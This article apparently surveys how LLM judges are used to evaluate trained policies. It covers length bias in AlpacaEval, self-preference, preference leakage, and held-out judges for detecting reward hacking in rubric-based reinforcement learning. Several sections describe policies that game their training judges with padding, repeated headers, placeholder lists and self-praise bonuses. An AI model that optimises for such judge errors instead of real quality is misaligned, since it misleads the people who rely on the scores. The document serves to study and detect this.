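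### How AlpacaEval produces a win rate

Researchers at Stanford released AlpacaEval in 2023. Version 2.0 produces its win rate in four steps:

1. The policy answers 805 instructions drawn from five public datasets.
2. The benchmark pairs each answer with a stored answer to the same instruction from the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo.
3. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers in random order and names the better one with a single token. The verdict is the probability that the judge gives to the policy's answer, for example 0.7.
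4. The average of the 805 verdicts, as a percentage, is the win rate. A policy that matches the baseline scores 50%.

The judge tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model itself to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

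To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For a policy $m$ and an instruction $x$, it is

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)} + \psi_m \gamma_x\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the policy's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length on the verdicts. The third term adjusts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy if both answers were equally long.

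Suppose the strength and difficulty terms sum to −0.4 on every instruction and the policy's longer answers add 0.6. The ordinary win rate is then $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, and the length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues changed the requested level of detail. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

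Length still affects scores after the length correction. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when asked to be concise and 30.3% when asked for detail, although Mixtral 8x7B's score barely changed. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a short answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised a Llama 3 8B policy's length-controlled score from 23% to 29% by changing only the length requested in the prompt.

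The regression can also fail to correct for length when a policy was trained with a reward model. It learns the effect of length from differences between one policy's answers. If training makes every answer longer by a similar amount, the length term is nearly constant and hard to tell apart from $\theta_m$, the policy's strength. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on $\phi_m$ so that nobody could raise a score by cutting weak answers short, but in this case the penalty favors attributing the effect of length to $\theta_m$.

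Length control also doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO with several reward models and interpreted consistent length-controlled gains as a sign of better quality rather than length bias. The gains make length an unlikely explanation, but a preference for confident phrasing or a certain layout, shared by the judge and the reward models, would also produce them.

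### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled 500 from the topics with high ratings. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the policy's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It compares each pair of answers twice, swapping their order, which gives 1,000 judgments. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, converts the judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

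An optional style control adds differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to that model. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the control on.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the average is the score.

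Li, Chiang and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on 20 leading models from early 2024:

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

The rank correlations are almost the same, but MT-Bench rarely separated two models with confidence. AlpacaEval's correlation is 0.92 here, while Dubois and colleagues found 0.98, which shows how much these correlations depend on the choice of models.

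### What the published agreement is worth in 2026

All three benchmarks remain in use, often with a different judge. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports all three, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge for AlpacaEval 2.0, the newer Arena-Hard v2.0 and two other benchmarks. *RSI Arena* (2026) scores post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, nine of which use an LLM judge.

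A benchmark's published agreement with human preferences does not carry over to a new judge. When Li, Chiang and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judges, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Two papers that use different judges can therefore report scores on the same benchmark that are not comparable. The metric can differ too, since EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, offers AlpacaEval without the length-controlled win rate.

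Developers also retire the models used as judges. *QUBRIC* (2026), which presents a method for writing training queries and rubrics, used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in its main experiments. Sonnet 4 was no longer available for the follow-up experiments, so the paper switched to Sonnet 4.6 and rescored every policy in each new table, including the reference policy. A team that saves its policies' responses can rescore them without retraining.

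Good agreement on a ranking of public models is also weak evidence that a judge can separate two policies trained from the same model. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and policies trained with competing reward models are usually closely matched. In *AERO* (2026), which tests a way of collecting feedback for online training, Arena-Hard with style control could not clearly separate the new method, online DPO and the starting policy, and it ranked the starting policy above two of the trained ones.

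### A model of shared error

A judge that cannot separate two policies gives an inconclusive result. A judge that shares the reward model's errors can give a confident wrong one. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $q(x,y)$ be its true quality. The reward model's score $r$ and the judge's score $j$ are

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + s(x,y) + e(x,y), \qquad j(x,y) = q(x,y) + \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the shared error, $e$ is the reward model's own error, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the judge has the shared error relative to the reward model (0 if not at all, 1 if equally). The formula omits the judge's own errors because training does not optimize for them.

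Training raises $r$, and it can do so by raising any of the three parts. If $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta S$ are the changes in average quality and average shared error between the starting policy and the trained one, the judge reports a gain of

$$\Delta J = \Delta Q + \lambda\,\Delta S$$

The judge's score does not include the reward model's own error $e$, so the judge does not score responses higher for exploiting $e$. It can therefore detect some overoptimization, but it still gives higher scores to responses that exploit $s$.

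Suppose a team trains one policy with reward model A and another with reward model B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rise in shared error | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gain according to a judge with λ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gain according to a judge with λ = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

A is the better reward model, but the judge with λ = 0.5 ranks B higher. The judge reverses the order whenever $\lambda(\Delta S_B - \Delta S_A)$ exceeds $\Delta Q_A - \Delta Q_B$, which here means λ above one third.

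### Why agreement on ordinary responses sets no limit

It is tempting to answer that the judge agrees with people, so λ must be small. But people and judges usually compare ordinary responses, and training changes which responses are common. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one, the judge's average error on the trained policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|j - q| \;\le\; \Big(\max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\,|j - q|$$

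Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge's average error on the starting policy's responses is 0.01. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, so the average error afterwards is at most 0.16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. At a KL distance of 10 nats, the trained policy's responses are typically about 22,000 times as likely as they were before, so this calculation no longer limits the error. The error may not grow that much, but measuring it on the starting policy's responses can't rule out that it will.

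Zheng and colleagues tested three judges that agreed with people about equally often on Chatbot Arena votes without ties: GPT-4 in 87% of cases, Claude v1 in 84% and GPT-3.5 in 83%. They also took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added length but no information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4, a difference that could not be predicted from their similar agreement rates. A policy trained against a reward model with the same weakness could learn to pad its lists, and Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 would reward it for doing so.

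A judge's high agreement with human annotators can come partly from a shared preference, such as one for longer answers. In AlpacaEval's validation, the original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator and 62.2% for a rule that always picks the longest answer.

Agreement also falls when correct answers are hard to recognize. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard judging prompt chose the better response 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

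### Self-preference

The simplest shared bias is a judge's preference for its own writing. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The judges also favored some other models, and the researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether judges prefer their own writing.

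Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same five models on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large gave itself 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. Mistral Large also scored the other models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about 7 points on average, so it favored itself by roughly 6 points. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, with two competitors above Mistral Large.

A bias of 6 points does not change the ranking of models that are 10 points apart, but it could easily decide a comparison between two reward models whose policies differ by 2 points. Li, Chiang and colleagues found a similarly small effect on rankings. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, five GPT models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and four Claude models 0.8 places lower.

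### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that was trained on answers from the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as judges and as sources of training data. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, and the judges compared these "students" on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

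If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero.

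For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

Every large score involves Gemini, so the results may depend heavily on one unusual judge. The measure detects only disagreement between two judges, and any preference they share cancels out, so the near-zero scores don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

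Further experiments with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between data source and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In most of these experiments, the students imitated text that the related model had written, whereas a reward model only scores text that the policy writes. In the test closest to reward-model validation, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of responses, and the students trained on those choices by DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. This figure is more relevant to reward models, but it comes from one student model and one pair of judges, and a long run of reinforcement learning might transfer more of a judge's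 preferences.

The bias seems to be transmitted through style. The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on subjective tasks such as writing, where developers most need reward models.

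### When reward models serve as evaluators

*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) examined reward models that researchers had used both to train and to evaluate policies. Some were barely better than guessing. GPT-J, which earlier work had used as an evaluator, chose the better response in only 45.3% of pairs on a test of harmlessness, and its scores matched human ratings poorly.

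The study then asked whether better reward models train better policies. It trained Alpaca-7B by PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Score from Starling-34B | GPT-4: wins / losses | People: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 56 / 33 | 51 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 62 / 30 | 58 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 78 / 22 | 80 / 8 |
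| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 79 / 16 | 80 / 2 |

The wins and losses are percentages of comparisons with the preferred responses in the test data.

The judges in this design were linked to the reward models in two ways. First, GPT-4 both relabelled the test data and judged the trained policies. It reversed the original human label in 28% of the pairs that the researchers kept, so "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-4. Second, Starling-34B scored a policy that had been trained with its smaller relative, Starling-7B. Without the human votes, a reader could not have ruled out that the reward models that agreed most with GPT-4 had simply trained the policies that GPT-4 preferred.

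The three human annotators largely confirmed the order. In their judgments, the top two policies differed only in their number of losses, but both were clearly ahead of the others. The related judges therefore did not produce a misleading ranking here, although ranking four reward models of very unequal quality is an easy test. On the helpfulness prompts, Starling-34B also scored the Pythia-trained policy higher than the policy trained with its own related reward model.

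### Tracing the links

A team can look for links between reward model and judge before it trains anything. The table lists them roughly from closest to loosest:

| Link | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt | *AERO* reports how often its reward model prefers the trained policy | Compare the model versions and prompts |
| Same family | Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for rewards and GPT-4.1 for evaluation | Check the developer and base model of each |
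| Reward model trained on labels from the judge or its relatives | Raychev and colleagues' evaluator had labelled the reward models' training data | Find out what produced the preference labels |
| Same rubric | Shao, Asai and colleagues avoided this link by testing with rubrics from other sources | Compare the criteria, then score again with independently written ones |
| Same prompts or raters | Frick and colleagues took labels, most prompts and final votes from Chatbot Arena | Search for overlapping prompts and test on a different source |
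| Common tastes | A Claude Sonnet training judge in *QUBRIC* rewarded longer responses | Pad or reformat responses without adding content and see whether both scores rise |

When the reward model is also the judge, its error $e$ counts as a gain, and no analysis of the scores can separate that error from quality. *AERO* therefore uses length-controlled AlpacaEval as its main external check.

Grading with the training rubrics might likewise have hidden the weak final results of the policy with the highest training reward in *DR Tulu*.

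The order in the table is only a guide, because nobody has measured all six links on one scale. The results on preference leakage do support the idea that more closely related models share more. But a widespread preference for longer responses can distort the scores more than a distant family connection, and using a judge from a different developer does not remove that preference.

Documentation is often incomplete, so it helps to test directly whether the judge and the reward model make the same errors. The team collects pairs of responses from the trained policies, has several people label each pair, and keeps the pairs on which the labelers agree. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 pairs and the judge on 150. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 30 pairs. If both are wrong on 100, they share many more errors than chance would produce. Some of the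 overlap may come from pairs that are hard for any model, so the team should read the pairs that both got wrong to see whether a particular style or mistake recurs.

### When a related judge is good enough

A link between the judge and the reward model is a reason to suspect a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. A good reward model and a good judge should agree often, because both measure real quality. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four LLM judges preferred the trained policy to the starting policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. Human annotators were more cautious but also favored the trained policy. A majority of them preferred it in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting policy in only 8.7%, and the rest were ties.

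A shared error also cancels out of a comparison if it affects both policies equally. If A and B in the worked example had each raised the shared error by 0.25, the judge with λ = 0.5 would have reported gains of 0.425 and 0.325. Both are too high by 0.125, but the gap of 0.10 is correct. Such a judge can rank the two reward models even though it exaggerates each policy's improvement over the starting policy. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) points out that Arena-Hard's original judge and baseline were both versions of GPT-4. If that makes the judge favor the baseline by a constant amount, every policy's score drops by the same amount.

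The comparison is fair only if the shared error changes by the same amount for both policies, which is not guaranteed even when the reward models are equally related to the judge. Two reward models trained on the same judge's labels may have learned its preferences to different degrees, or one policy may have moved further from its starting point. The riskiest comparison is between a reward model that is related to the judge and one that is not, because the bias then favors the related one.

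Replacing a strong related judge with a weak unrelated one can make matters worse, because the team can lose a lot of accuracy. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Combining strong judges from different developers is often better. When Li, Chiang and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation rose to 0.965, higher than for either judge alone.

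In the worked example, averaging the judge with λ = 0.5 and an equally good judge with λ = 0 gives an effective λ of 0.25. The reported gains become 0.325 for A and 0.30 for B, which puts them in the right order. If both judges had the same length bias, averaging them would not reduce it.

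## Checking the gains with judges kept out of training

A team can learn more from a held-out judge, which supplies no training rewards, by using it throughout a run instead of only at the end. At regular checkpoints, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts, and the training and held-out judges both grade the answers. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores level off or fall, the later gains are in doubt.

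Both judges should use the same instructions and criteria, or a gap between their curves could come from the wording of the grading prompt. Having both judges grade the same answers also removes differences due to which answers the policy sampled. The *Autorubric* run mentioned earlier is a two-judge check of this kind, with Gemini and GPT as judges.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with physician-written criteria, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22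 points from its peak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so a team can afford it for periodic checks but not for grading every training response.

The held-out judge's scores also distinguished two training recipes that the training judge's scores did not. Yang and colleagues repeated the runs but left a random half of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. On the medical prompts, the average training reward between steps 400 and 600 was 98.0% with the full rubrics and 97.6% with the reduced ones. Over the same steps, the average score from Claude, the held-out judge, was 28.2% with the full rubrics and 30.1% with the reduced ones. On science questions, Claude's scores averaged 50.4% with the full rubrics and 57.4% with the reduced ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so the medical difference may be noise.

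### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training judge and kept the rest of the recipe the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses only for evaluation. A criterion counted towards the score only if all three models accepted it.

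Before training, they compared both training judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. The percentages are shares of all criteria:

| Training judge | Agreed with the panel, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreed with the panel, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

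The panel's score rose together with gpt-oss-120b's when gpt-oss-120b supplied the rewards. When the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied them, its own score rose sharply, but the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. On the medical prompts, the panel's score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450, so by the panel's standard the policy improved at first but gained nothing in the second half of the run.

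To find out how many of the training judge's new credits were mistaken, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps on 300 test prompts:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}(t)\, R_{ik}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}(t)}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ in the rubric for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one. $R_{ik}(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Both are 0 otherwise.

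Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel members reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1, and two of the three reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. This makes it a conservative estimate, since counting majority rejections as well would raise it to 60%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. The problem was not limited to a small policy, because the rate also rose about 25 points from near 39% for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

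The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. Random variation in responses and verdicts makes some criteria gain or lose credit at every checkpoint. As the policy runs out of real improvements, mistaken credits can make up a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same. Whatever the cause, a further rise in the training judge's score is weaker evidence of real improvement than it was early in the run.

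Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, and sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something that the response had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

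### How far to trust the panel

The panel was not clearly more accurate than the strong training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 verdicts from experts in each domain, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passing and failing criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 on medical criteria and 80.1 on science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

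GPT-5.4, one of the panel's judges, also comes from the same developer as both training judges. If it shares one of their mistakes, the panel does not reject the criterion unanimously, so the exploitation rate does not count the case.

As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues scored the medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of the gain (the paper's text gives 25%). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. This supports the panel's results, although GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model and each condition had only one run.

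### Faults in the criteria

A held-out judge that uses the training rubric can catch criteria that the training judge credits by mistake, but it still misses qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy on 500 prompts. When the three panel models graded with the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared the responses without rubrics, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

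On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89, and the responses became nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content, which may explain why the policy kept adding material.

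The size of this reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. Judges grading without rubrics had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the policy had learned to do. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of the judge by using one judge to grade the same responses against two sets of criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with rewards from Doubao-mini, then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the responses against two sets of HealthBench criteria. On criteria written for each individual prompt, which resemble the training rubrics, the average score over three seeds rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set that reflects a consensus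 among physicians, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss on the physicians' criteria, but a smaller one, as would happen if the two shared errors. Before training, the related judge accepted the response and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, the share was nearly half. Agreement between the related judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro before training would therefore have been a poor estimate of their agreement afterward.

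Two judges without rubrics also compared the trained policies with the untrained model in four domains:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely, although neither had supplied training rewards. A team using only one judge would have confidently reached the opposite conclusion from a team using only the other. The comparison alone does not show which judge was right.

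### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to track a run without any judge. It relies on the policy's ability to write much better answers when it can see the rubric. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. Successful training should teach the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

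At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then assigns a probability to each response twice, once with the rubric and once without. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the signal is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

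A response whose average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it contributes −0.3 to the signal, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak training judge, the signal peaked midway through the run, while that judge's score was still rising. High correlations are easier to get when two curves both rise and then level off, so the timing of the peak is the more useful result.

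Stopping at that peak brought little practical gain. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping there lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. The signal also cannot detect a poor rubric, because it compares the policy only with its own rubric-guided answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained policy.

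### Can a fixed bias make the curves part?

Yang and colleagues argue that the size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, since one judge may be stricter, but that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make their curves diverge. The second claim holds for some forms of bias but not others.

It holds for a constant offset, which moves a judge's whole curve up or down without changing its rises and falls.

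The claim also holds, in a weaker form, for random mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion with probability $f$ and wrongly fails a met one with probability $m$, whatever the response looks like. If the policy truly meets a share $q$ of the criteria, the judge's average score is

$$f + (1 - f - m)\,q$$

*Checking the Checkers* uses this relationship to analyze noisy rewards. With $f$ = 0.2 and $m$ = 0.1, the measured score rises from 0.41 to 0.55 when $q$ rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The measured curve is flatter than the true one, and the distance between them shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05. But as long as $f + m$ is below 1, the score moves in the same direction as quality. Random mistakes can therefore change the gap between two judges, but they cannot make one judge's average rise while the other's falls.

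The claim fails for a fixed preference. Suppose the training judge measures quality perfectly, while the held-out judge always deducts 0.2 from answers of more than 800 words. During training, average quality, and therefore the training judge's average score, rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the share of long answers rises from 10% to 90%. The held-out judge's average score falls from 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 to 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42. The two scores move in opposite directions even though the policy improved and the held-out judge's rule never changed.

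Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this kind of divergence by biasing the training reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, Qwen3.5-27B scores each response against a rubric. The training reward adds a bonus of 0.5 to this score if the response has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. The score without the bonus, called the clean reward, serves as the reference.

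They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, with four features on each of two datasets. In six of them, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the training reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The rule for the bonus stayed the same throughout, but the bonus's average effect grew because the policy produced the feature more often.

A judge's error rates can also change as the responses change. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study did not involve training, but a policy that improves during a run could cause a similar shift.

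Divergence beyond what sampling noise could produce therefore proves that at least one judge's errors depend on what the policy writes, but it does not show which judge's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and look for further evidence. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of all criteria where Claude did not, while Claude accepted only 2.5% where GPT-4o-mini did not. The late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Together with Claude's falling scores, this evidence makes an error in the training judge the most likely explanation.

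### When the held-out judges approve as well

If the two judges' curves stay close, either the policy has improved or both judges share an error that the policy has learned to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues provide the clearest example of a policy exploiting a shared error in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

The study used gpt-oss-120b's scores as synthetic ground truth, treating them as the true standard. It had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on its scores.

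Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using GRPO without a KL penalty. At checkpoints throughout training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from their training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the collapse, and neither did adding a KL penalty. When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising and ended high.

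Static agreement would not have predicted this. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge matched gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Final scores of the policies from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
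| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with the imitation stage | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge failed, while those trained with the lowest-agreement judge seemed to succeed. Very large differences in accuracy may still matter. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which training with judges of at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while training with judges of at least 92% accuracy improved it.

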